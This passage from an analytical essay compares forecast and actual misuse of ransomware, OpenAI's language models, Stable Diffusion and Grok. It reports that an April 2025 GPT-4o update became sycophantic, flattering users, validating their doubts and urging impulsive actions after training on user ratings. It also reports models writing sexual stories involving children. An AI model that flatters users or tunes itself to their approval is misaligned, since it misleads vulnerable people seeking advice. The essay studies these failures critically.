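| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million | – | – |

Neither source is complete. FinCEN's data cover only what financial institutions report and include some attempted payments. Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more addresses, and expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. Even so, payments seem to have stopped growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025 total is somewhat below those for 2020 and 2021.

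Attacks have kept increasing. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to 28%, possibly the lowest ever. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports new highs in ransomware activity that quarter. Ransoms are only part of the damage. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated $2.5 billion, about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year.

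Some gangs no longer encrypt anything, so they can do without the technique from 1996, but they still need a way to get paid. They steal data and threaten to publish it, which the gang CL0P first did on a large scale in early 2021. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the victims in that campaign paid, though such campaigns have since become less profitable. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that by October 2026 gangs were phoning and emailing senior lawyers to trick them into exposing their firms' data.

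### Other explanations for the growth of ransomware

Computers also became much better connected. In the mid-1990s a typical home computer went online only when its owner dialled in, and Popp had to use the post both to reach his victims and to collect their money. In May 2017 a single program, WannaCry, locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. Firms that depend on their networks also have more reason to pay quickly to restore them. Connectivity probably explains much of the rise in the number of possible victims. It explains the timing less well, since most large firms were online long before the affiliate schemes became common.

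Extortion software existed before Bitcoin, so criminals could evidently collect some money by other means. But the median ransom payment reported to FinCEN for 2024 was about $155,000, and a criminal would struggle to receive that much by post or through a bank without getting caught.

A third possibility is that some states shelter the offenders. British police could arrest Popp, but they cannot easily arrest someone in Russia. In 2025 governments sanctioned Media Land, a company that hosted servers for cybercriminals, but its location in Russia is only indirect evidence that the state protects it. The evidence that policing affects the gangs' income is better. American authorities disrupted the ALPHV/BlackCat gang in December 2023 and, with their British counterparts, LockBit in February 2024. The payments reported to FinCEN fell by a third in 2024, although incidents fell by only 2%. Better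 backups may also have contributed to the fall in payments.

Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, blames insurers and recovery firms for making ransoms a routine business expense. That could help explain why some victims pay so much, but it fits poorly with the falling share of victims who pay, which was below 21% in one negotiating firm's cases in the third quarter of 2026.

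These explanations are compatible and affect different terms in the formula for expected harm. Affiliate schemes increase the number of people with access to the tools. Connectivity increases the number of attempts each person can make, while Bitcoin and safe havens make it less likely that anyone stops the attacker from getting paid. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because Bitcoin became available almost everywhere at once, whereas Suri and Jack could compare places that gained many M-Pesa agents with places that gained few.

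### Foreseeing a technique and foreseeing its spread

Young and Yung predicted the technique correctly and came close on the method of payment. In their scheme, one attacker wrote the program, collected the money and unlocked the files. They did not foresee a market in which developers, affiliates and sellers of access each did part of the job, which let people with little skill take part.

Their experiment showed that victims without backups could not recover their files without the attacker's help. Their critics doubted that anyone would pay, and the experiment could not settle that question. The answer depended on payment systems, policing and how well victims had prepared, which more thorough testing of the program would not have revealed.

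Ransomware is only partly an example of a harm that experts missed. Two researchers described the attack years in advance and recommended regular backups, which security firms now credit with helping victims refuse to pay. Most people ignored the warning because they did not believe the attack would spread.

The M-Pesa team learned how the service might spread by watching a few hundred people use it. A pilot like this would be less useful for learning about criminal use. Faulu picked the borrowers who took part, and a criminal has no reason to join a trial in which the organisers watch every payment. The pilot also could not have revealed the problems with loans and betting, because those services connected to M-Pesa only later.

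Kenya's central bank responded to the change in scale. It took little interest in the pilot, which had few users and posed little risk. When Safaricom proposed offering much the same service nationwide, the bank asked for demonstrations, documents and a formal legal opinion before it agreed not to object, and Safaricom launched ten days after that.

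## The GPT-3 API and ChatGPT, where misuse differed from the forecast

Like the M-Pesa team, which learned from a pilot what borrowers wanted, OpenAI hoped to learn how people would misuse its language models by giving a few people access first. It published its concerns in advance and later described the misuse it had found. It had mainly feared political disinformation, but the cases it singled out included spam and racist fiction. ChatGPT then caused problems that involved no malicious user.

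### GPT-2 and the fear of automated propaganda

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) warned that people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It added that there might be uses OpenAI could not yet anticipate. OpenAI withheld the full model and published a version 8% of its size.

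OpenAI released three larger versions over the next nine months and gave outside researchers early access to study the risks. In August OpenAI reported that Cornell University researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although some of the samples were hand-picked. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for four ideologies. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI felt the process had helped it anticipate malicious uses. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

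Those studies tested what GPT-2 could do for a propagandist, and OpenAI also tried to find out whether propagandists wanted it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the much larger GPT-3, reports that the company monitored forums where people discussed misinformation, malware and fraud. Forum members often discussed GPT-2, especially when it was in the press, but OpenAI found few experiments and no successful misuse. Threat analysts saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. The researchers concluded that low- and mid-skilled attackers posed no immediate threat, but that more reliable models could change this.

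In December 2019 the Utah start-up Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and GPT-2 writes what happens next. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that the game gained 100,000 players that month. Some quickly found that it wrote sexual content fluently, and in the early months players posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. These warnings appeared on the game's own community pages, while the forums OpenAI said it monitored were about fraud and disinformation.

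### A private beta and an open-ended game

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3 to selected customers in a private beta, without publishing the model's weights. OpenAI (2020) said the API would bring in revenue, spare small companies the cost of running a very large model, and let OpenAI change people's access if harmful uses appeared. It promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also admitted, as quoted in IT Pro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’*, that its models might do harm "in ways that we haven't thought of yet".

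By September 2020 developers had to pass an OpenAI review before they could launch an application. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, because OpenAI considered those that produced large amounts of text from any prompt especially prone to misuse. It suggested precautions such as filters, human oversight and limits on the length of inputs and outputs.

Latitude, the company behind the extremely open-ended game AI Dungeon, got early access to GPT-3 that summer, and OpenAI promoted the game in its marketing. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. In April 2021, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories about children. A player who had discovered a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four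 days that month. He found words suggesting explicit sexual content in 31% of a sample of 188,000 stories, though a word search cannot show how many of them involved children.

The two companies' accounts differ. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's staff recall that they learned of the stories and started the discussion with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit such material. This suggests that the earlier policy had not explicitly covered it. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, recalls in an essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard* that the model sometimes started the sexual scenes. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses altogether. Adler says this was because some users formed intense emotional attachments to chatbots, and the company had no tools to manage this safely.

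The safeguards failed here, since OpenAI had identified open-ended applications as risky and then exempted one from its filters. The forecast was also incomplete. Nearly every misuse that OpenAI listed in 2019 and 2020 involved text meant for somebody else, such as a voter or the target of a scam. AI Dungeon's players were mostly writing for themselves, and their stories stayed private unless they chose to share them.

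OpenAI ended the waitlist for the API on 18 November 2021. Until then its staff had vetted developers by hand, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards, including a free content filter, made the change possible. It also published a longer list of banned content. The list now included adult material because OpenAI's system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

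### What OpenAI had found by March 2022

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews almost two years of the API. The company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had first designed its rules and detection systems around risks researchers predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes computer code. The misuse it then found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some uses and had underestimated how common others would be, but it does not specify which examples belong to which group.

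According to a footnote, OpenAI set a maximum length for the model's output because it expected propagandists to automate the long misleading articles that people had written by hand in earlier influence operations. When it later piloted longer outputs, it found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, because people could use them to spread misleading content or make it look popular.

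OpenAI does not explain why the limit did so little. The reason is probably that spam messages and role-play turns are usually short enough to fit under a limit, and that someone who wants a long article can request it in parts. The threat model was based on how propagandists had worked when people had to write every word. However, the pilot is limited evidence about propagandists, because OpenAI tested long-form writing with a small number of customers, who had more reason to follow the rules than a covert political group would.

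Existing tests were also a poor match for the misuse OpenAI saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, which cannot show what a model will write in response to open-ended prompts. Others left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found was correlated with misuse. The company began building its own tests and filters based on what it had learned from running the API.

Some of the benefits were unexpected too. Customers used the API to summarise large collections of written feedback, which had not been feasible before. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, as research into long-term AI safety, but developers also overwhelmingly preferred it. Limits on how often customers could use the model were meant to curb spam, but they also helped customers control their spending. Copywriters became much more productive, which sometimes eliminated jobs. This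 was less surprising because OpenAI had predicted AI writing assistants in 2019.

The retrospective gives no figures for each type of misuse, and it does not establish that disinformation was rare. A propagandist's request for a short political comment can look like anyone else's, because the deception happens later, when fake accounts post the comment. Racist role-play is easier to recognise from the text alone. OpenAI's vetting may also have kept some propagandists out, in which case the forecast helped to prevent the harm it described. The hundreds of cases include only misuse that OpenAI could detect among the users it had approved, and the public might have misused an unrestricted API differently.

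### ChatGPT as a new interface

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People in most of the world could use its models for free, as its chief executive, Altman, noted in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, an improved successor to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained further for conversation. Developers could already use similar models through the API. For most people, the bigger change was being able to type a question into a box and get an answer.

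Better training, as well as the interface, reduced the skill a user needed. Users of the original GPT-3 often had to show it a few examples of what they wanted, while models trained to follow instructions needed fewer. It is hard to say how much training and the interface each contributed. ChatGPT also removed a check that OpenAI had with the API, where it could ask a developer who an application's users were and what they would do with it. ChatGPT was a single application that accepted almost any request from the public, the kind of product that OpenAI's reviewers in 2020 had considered especially open to misuse.

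Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the service by July 2025. The team, which included OpenAI economists, used software to classify messages so that no researcher had to read them. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations, when the service had 700 million weekly users.

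Most ChatGPT use was ordinary. Writing and practical guidance, such as tutoring and health tips, each made up about 28% of messages, and searching for information made up 21%. Programming accounted for only 4.2%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, although a Harvard Business Review article based on posts in online forums had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI.

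Even a small share of ChatGPT messages is a large number. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives the total in its title, and 1.9% of that is about 48 million messages a day. The narrow category leaves out some personal advice, since the researchers counted questions about health and self-care as practical guidance.

Uses also changed after people signed up. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% in about a year, and over two-thirds of the growth in these messages came from existing users. An assessor who knew who would sign up could still have misjudged what they would do a year later.

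The study sorted messages by topic and was not designed to measure misuse, so an honest sales email and a fraudulent one would both count as writing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, points out that outsiders cannot look inside such categories. Its researchers instead paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share 202,590 conversations, though people who have used a chatbot for crime are unlikely to volunteer the evidence. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion. These were less common than other kinds but gradually increasing, and 43.3% were role-play and 24.3% were about mental health.

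### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff clearly saw the problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

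OpenAI designed its safety tests mostly to find misuse, and this was not misuse. The tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by a malicious user and on the model's answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, the company also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Other tests covered mathematics, coding and general conversation. Experts then talked to the model, and a small group of ordinary users tried it.

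None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Some experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users liked it, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. Their approval was a poor guide here because people often enjoy flattery.

The same bias may have affected the training. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users relied on overall measures such as ratings and usage, which did not show the model's behavior in enough detail.

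A more direct test for sycophancy could have helped. Adler argues that developers had known about the problem for years and could check for it with less than $10 of computing power. OpenAI said it would add such tests and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It later began using past conversations to test new models.

ChatGPT's audience stayed much the same during the few days the update was live, so the immediate cause of the harm was the change in the model's behaviour. But distribution affected how serious the harm could be. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery is more dangerous when someone asks whether their family is plotting against them than when they want help with a cover letter.

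### How wrong the forecast was

The table compares OpenAI's published expectations with what it or the game's players later found.

| Use | Earlier expectation | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | A main concern from February 2019 | No strong evidence with GPT-2 by November 2019; no figures for GPT-3 in March 2022 |
| Spam | Named in February 2019 and June 2020 | Found by March 2022, including spam for dubious medical products |
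| Sexual role-play | Not named in 2019 or at the API's launch in 2020 | Players noticed it from December 2019; OpenAI acted in April 2021 |
| Racist role-play | February 2019 list named only abusive posts on social media | Found by March 2022 |
| Personal advice | "Dialogue agents" named as a benefit in February 2019 | A common use by April 2025 |

OpenAI listed spam as a possible misuse from the beginning, but it misjudged how common different misuses would be. This mattered because the company used its forecast to decide which safeguards to build. A limit on long articles and a detection system for political content were of little use against someone advertising a fake cure in two sentences.

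OpenAI has a good defence of how it treated medical spam. Most of the surprises in the 2022 retrospective were minor compared with a large disinformation campaign, and a developer with limited staff should accept some surprises of this kind to prepare for worse ones. This defence is weaker for the sexual stories about children and for conversations with people in crisis. Fortune (2025) reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that their son had discussed methods with ChatGPT. The lawsuit does not prove that the chatbot caused his death, but it shows that the possible harms of private conversations are not all small.

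Greater capability also had some influence. A long-time AI Dungeon player told WIRED that the switch to GPT-3 brought a sharp jump in storytelling ability, including in sexual stories. More capable models presumably also made ChatGPT's advice more worth seeking. But people were already using GPT-2, whose weights were public, for sexual role-play. For this use at least, the ability existed before OpenAI assessed GPT-3, and the company could have learned about the problem by reading posts by players of one popular game.

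The best argument in OpenAI's favour is that its staged release worked. Because the model stayed on its servers and the number of customers grew slowly, the company could see what people were doing, change its rules and block offenders before ChatGPT existed. Even so, GPT-3 had been in AI Dungeon for about nine months before OpenAI's monitoring system discovered the misuse there.

Choosing the first users is also difficult. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that staged release may not reveal every use of a model, and suggests that a neutral third party choose who gets early access so that a wider range of uses comes to light. Some of OpenAI's early customers were informative, including Replika, a companion chatbot that VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists among the companies that tried the API before its launch in 2020.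 OpenAI therefore had a customer whose users confided in an AI almost five years before OpenAI named the use of AI for personal advice as a lesson of the GPT-4o update. By then this use was far more common, but the company had not updated its launch tests to match.

OpenAI has also struggled to decide whether to allow erotica since the dispute over AI Dungeon. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow it for verified adults. OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that one reason was a system for predicting users' ages that was wrong more than 10% of the time. With hundreds of millions of users, even a much lower error rate could have given many children access.

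## Stable Diffusion, an image model anyone could download

OpenAI could change the rules for AI Dungeon's players because GPT-3 ran on the company's servers. In 2022 OpenAI also kept DALL·E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures, on its servers and admitted people from a waiting list. On 22 August that year, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with similar abilities. The programmer Willison (2022) wrote a few days later that the crucial difference was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model at home.

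### What the developers checked first

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI began with DALL·E 2's training data, using classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures. OpenAI set them to remove too much rather than too little, because it thought teaching a model something later would be easier than making it forget. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. To check the method, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, and the one trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit pictures. The filters also removed more pictures of women than of men, which OpenAI corrected by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight.

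In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL·E 2. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to let only trusted users in at first, and OpenAI started with about 400 people. By 18 May users had made more than 3 million images. Jang (2022) reports in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and closed the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, there would have been fewer than 450 confirmed violations. That count includes only what OpenAI detected, among users it had mostly picked by hand.

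OpenAI could also relax a rule once it felt ready. It had rejected uploads of realistic faces to prevent deepfakes (convincing fake images of real people). In September 2022 it began to allow these uploads, saying it had built better ways to detect misuse (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces*, 2022). It dropped the waiting list the same month, and by then the service had over 1.5 million users.

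Stability AI tested its model on a larger scale, with more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day before the public release, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company said this had given it "numerous insights" but published no figures on misuse. The main written account of possible misuse was in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, which two of the model's creators wrote to accompany the weights. They copied the misuse section from the card for a different model, DALL·E Mini. That section prohibits impersonating people without their consent, and sexual content without the consent of "the people who might see it", but no entry deals specifically with the person shown in a sexual image. The creators also warned that the training data contained adult material and was unfit for product use without further safety measures.

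Stability AI released the model with a licence that restricted harmful uses and with a filter for unwanted images that was on by default. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company noted that people could readily adjust the filter and asked everyone to use the model ethically.

| Safeguard | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion after download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtered to remove sexual and violent images | Still contained adult material |
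| Filter on results | On OpenAI's servers | On the user's computer, under the user's control |
| Rules of use | OpenAI could close accounts | A licence, with no way to see who broke it |
| Monitoring | Automatic detection and human reviewers | None by the developer |

People had predicted misuse before the release. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) included a warning about fake images of public figures. The model had leaked early, and users of the anonymous message board 4chan were already making nude images with it, according to the news site ActuIA. Stability AI therefore had less excuse for surprise than OpenAI did with AI Dungeon. Its published documents list several relevant misuses but do not estimate how many people would attempt them, and the company released the model in a way that left it unable to respond.

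The comparison with DALL·E 2 does not isolate the effect of distribution, because OpenAI had tried to stop its model from learning to make explicit images. The two systems therefore also differed in their capability for the misuse that followed. But OpenAI's filtering would have offered less protection if it had published the weights. Its reason for filtering so strictly was that a model can easily learn new things later, and anyone who has the weights can train it further.

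### What downloading changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five distinguishing properties of open weights. As Zhang summarises them, more people get access, they can customise the model more, they can run and adapt it on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use. If someone used Stable Diffusion to humiliate a colleague, Stability AI would have no account to close and would probably never find out.

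People can also retrain the model cheaply. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, called W. Ordinary retraining could change all one million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin grids, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), and uses W + BA in place of W, so it has to learn only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. People can use this method to teach a model a drawing style for illustration or the face of someone they want to harass.

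*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that people were making such additions with as few as 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Others who could not have made the finished file can download it and combine it with the original model. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion's release, and the first model labelled "Celebrity" appeared there that month.

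### A public library of other people's faces

By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models with that label, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Hawkins and his co-authors treat the label as a sign of a deepfake model because nearly all the models they looked at imitated real people. Some targets were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

A smaller group of the 2,804 accounts uploaded many of the models. One account uploaded 975, while half uploaded only one each. Money earned on the site does not seem to have been the main motive, because tips for all the models totaled about $1,500.

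The researchers also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model, on Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face. They identified 2,081 that imitated real people, and 96% of these depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of them and Hugging Face hosted 197. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, while Civitai's dealt mainly with a model's sample pictures, so a model could stay up if those were decent. Civitai's users were also more interested in images to begin with, which probably explains part of the gap.

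A download count is a poor measure of harm, because one person might download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures. It is also unclear how many of the models had a sexual purpose. Many may not have, since only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but uploaders had reason to avoid such words, and Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images to find out what the models could do.

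### Who the targets are

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts for 41 days in early 2026 from a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images of someone. Their software identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, often people the requesters knew.

The researchers present this as a shift from earlier years, when studies found that ordinary people made up 4.7% of targets. Part of the difference arises because an earlier study examined a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board had no such rule. The small majority is also uncertain, because the software that sorted celebrities from others was right on only 88% of 100 test images. The requests are stronger evidence, because about 75% of the 16,876 requests concerned people who were not celebrities.

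Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL accounted for 42.4% of the fully synthetic images, and Flux for 15.3%. Wan, an open-weight video model, made about two-thirds of the videos. These shares come from a commercial detector that estimates which model made an image, and they exclude real photographs edited to remove someone's clothes. Still, versions of a model family first released in 2022 were apparently the most common source of the fully synthetic images more than three years later.

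Although anyone could download the weights for free, most people on the board asked volunteers to run the models for them. They posted a photograph and waited for someone with the skill and equipment to respond, which happened for at least 23% of requests. Sixty-one people who posted under a name produced about a fifth of all the material, and 17 of them also taught others.

Removing models after they were posted had limited success. Cui and colleagues found links to 1,451 models that their makers described as sexual. Nearly all the links led to an archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the models there at least once, but people could still download them from the archive.

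This is one reason that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends looking beyond the model. It maps 11 kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images. People create the images with datasets, models and simple apps, and distribute them through other channels. They find the tools through online communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores, while code-hosting sites, other service providers and payment companies keep the business running. When Reddit banned a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers in 2018, many members moved to a dedicated site. The map shows where someone could intervene, but not which intervention would prevent the most harm.

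Figures on child abuse images need similar care. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and the charity says in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that open-source video models became much more available that year. The latest figures cover 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

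These totals imply that the charity found about 7,000 still images in 2024 and over a third fewer in 2025, before the number rose again. Offenders probably did not lose interest for a year, and the charity warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. The jump in video is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the totals do not measure how much of the material was made with open-weight models.

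### Music, X-rays and brain scans

The same freedom to alter the model led to good uses that its creators had not listed in their model card, which mentioned art, design, education and research on image generators. In December 2022 two engineers, Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros, used Stable Diffusion to make music. They retrained it on spectrograms, pictures that show which pitches are present in a sound at each moment. Their version, Riffusion, drew a new spectrogram from a description, such as a style of jazz, and ordinary software turned it into sound.

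In *RoentGen* (2022), medical researchers Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues also retrained Stable Diffusion to produce chest X-rays from written descriptions. Hospitals have few images of some conditions, and artificial ones can help to train diagnostic software. A program trained on real and artificial X-rays did about 5% better than one trained on real X-rays alone.

In *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*, Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) used Stable Diffusion, without retraining it, to turn brain scans of people looking at photographs into rough reconstructions of what they saw. They found simple mathematical relationships between brain activity and the numbers the model uses internally to represent a picture, then used these relationships to produce reconstructions from new scans. This required access to the inside of the model, which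 customers of DALL·E 2 did not have.

Harmful versions were also a minority of the altered models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Of 10,991 versions of Stable Diffusion, about 90% were neither made for sexual images nor based on a real person, judging by their names and descriptions. The 90% includes some models whose makers hid their purpose, and some of the harmless ones may have little value. The balance was worse for Flux, where 29% of versions imitated real people.

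Counting models can't show whether the release did more good than harm, because there is no common unit for comparing a picture that drives a teenager out of school with a new tool for radiologists. But several of the benefits depended on access to the weights, so some of them would have been lost if the developer had offered the model only through a website.

### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues also proposed a framework for judging the marginal risk of open weights. Under it, an analyst should name the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, and show what risk open models add. The analyst should also assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

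People had been using Photoshop to make fake sexual images of real people for years before Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022. Reddit users were swapping celebrities' faces into pornography in 2017, and DeepNude, an app that "undressed" women in photographs, had more than 95,000 users by 2019. Bans by websites were the main defence, and they moved the activity elsewhere. The better face-swapping tools took considerable skill to use, and the results were often unconvincing.

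Open weights made fake images more realistic and let one skilled person package a victim's likeness for thousands of others to use. This added substantial risk in 2022, even though the basic misuse was old. The baseline has since changed, and many users would now have alternatives if Stable Diffusion disappeared. Commercial apps charge as little as six cents for an undressed image, and people have made sexualised pictures with closed systems, including Grok, an image editor built into the social network X.

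Distribution accounts for much of the early growth in fake images of celebrities, but the spread to targeting classmates and colleagues also required better technology. By 2026 a single photograph was enough to make a video of someone, which even a competent user of the 2022 model could not have done. This helps explain how people without many public pictures became targets.

The framework works less well when releases come one after another. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little. If ten releases each raise yearly harm by 8%, no single one looks alarming, but together they more than double it (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16).

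Something like this may have happened with Flux in August 2024. Uploads of "Celebrity" models rose sharply that month, and by December 44% of the Flux additions on Civitai imitated real people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to better pictures and cheaper retraining. The timing fits, though other changes on the site could have contributed. People could already make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, so an assessor who considered only whether the misuse was already possible would have missed the increase. Estimating how many more people would do it might have caught it.

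A similar comparison applies to more dangerous knowledge. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology problems that could matter for weapons. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Each of the three developers could cite the other two companies' models to argue that its own added little.

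Judging a release by its marginal risk makes sense when a harmful ability is already available everywhere, because a developer that withholds its model then gives up the benefits and prevents almost nothing. Measuring every release against the tools of, say, 2021 would also blame the newest developer for everything its competitors had done. Both comparisons are useful, because a developer needs to know what its own release adds, and a government deciding whether to limit a whole class of releases needs to know the total. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restrictions on open weights as one of the strongest available safeguards, but according to Zhang there is no clear procedure for imposing them.

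### Describing the attacker before an irreversible release

In June 2026, Zhang proposed that developers write down which attackers they are worried about before they run their tests or make any of these comparisons, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. The description would grade an attacker's subject knowledge, organisation and infrastructure, as well as skill, money and time. This should make it harder for developers to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results, and it would let outsiders compare different developers' tests.

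Developers have the strongest reason to write a profile of the likely misuser when they release open weights, because they cannot correct a mistake later. They also have to consider attackers who alter the model, so testing only the version they plan to publish would be inadequate. Writing a profile might have forced Stability AI to decide whether its likely misuser could retrain a model or find someone who would.

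Zhang applies the method only to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, where a single capable attacker can do enormous damage. The person asking for images on 4chan has a photograph of someone they know but no money or relevant skill, so they would rank near the bottom on nearly every attribute. To assess the risk from that person, a developer would also need to estimate how many similar people there are and whether a skilled stranger will do the work for free.

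## Grok on X, an image editor built into a social network

People on the 4chan board who wanted a sexual image of a classmate had to post a photograph and wait for a stranger with the right software to alter it. On the social network X, users could instead ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a public account on X, and users can reply to someone's photograph with a request to change it. Grok then posts the altered picture publicly.

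Journalists reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress people in photos when users asked, about seven months before the flood of images that made Grok notorious in January 2026. xAI owned X, so one company controlled the model, its filters and the platform that gave it an audience.

### The edit button and the surge

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users start altering a real photo with one click, The Independent reports. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest then rose sharply. Users asked Grok to strip women and children in photos, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. On 6 January, X's head of product,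 Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

X limited Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January (9 January in British reports). On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

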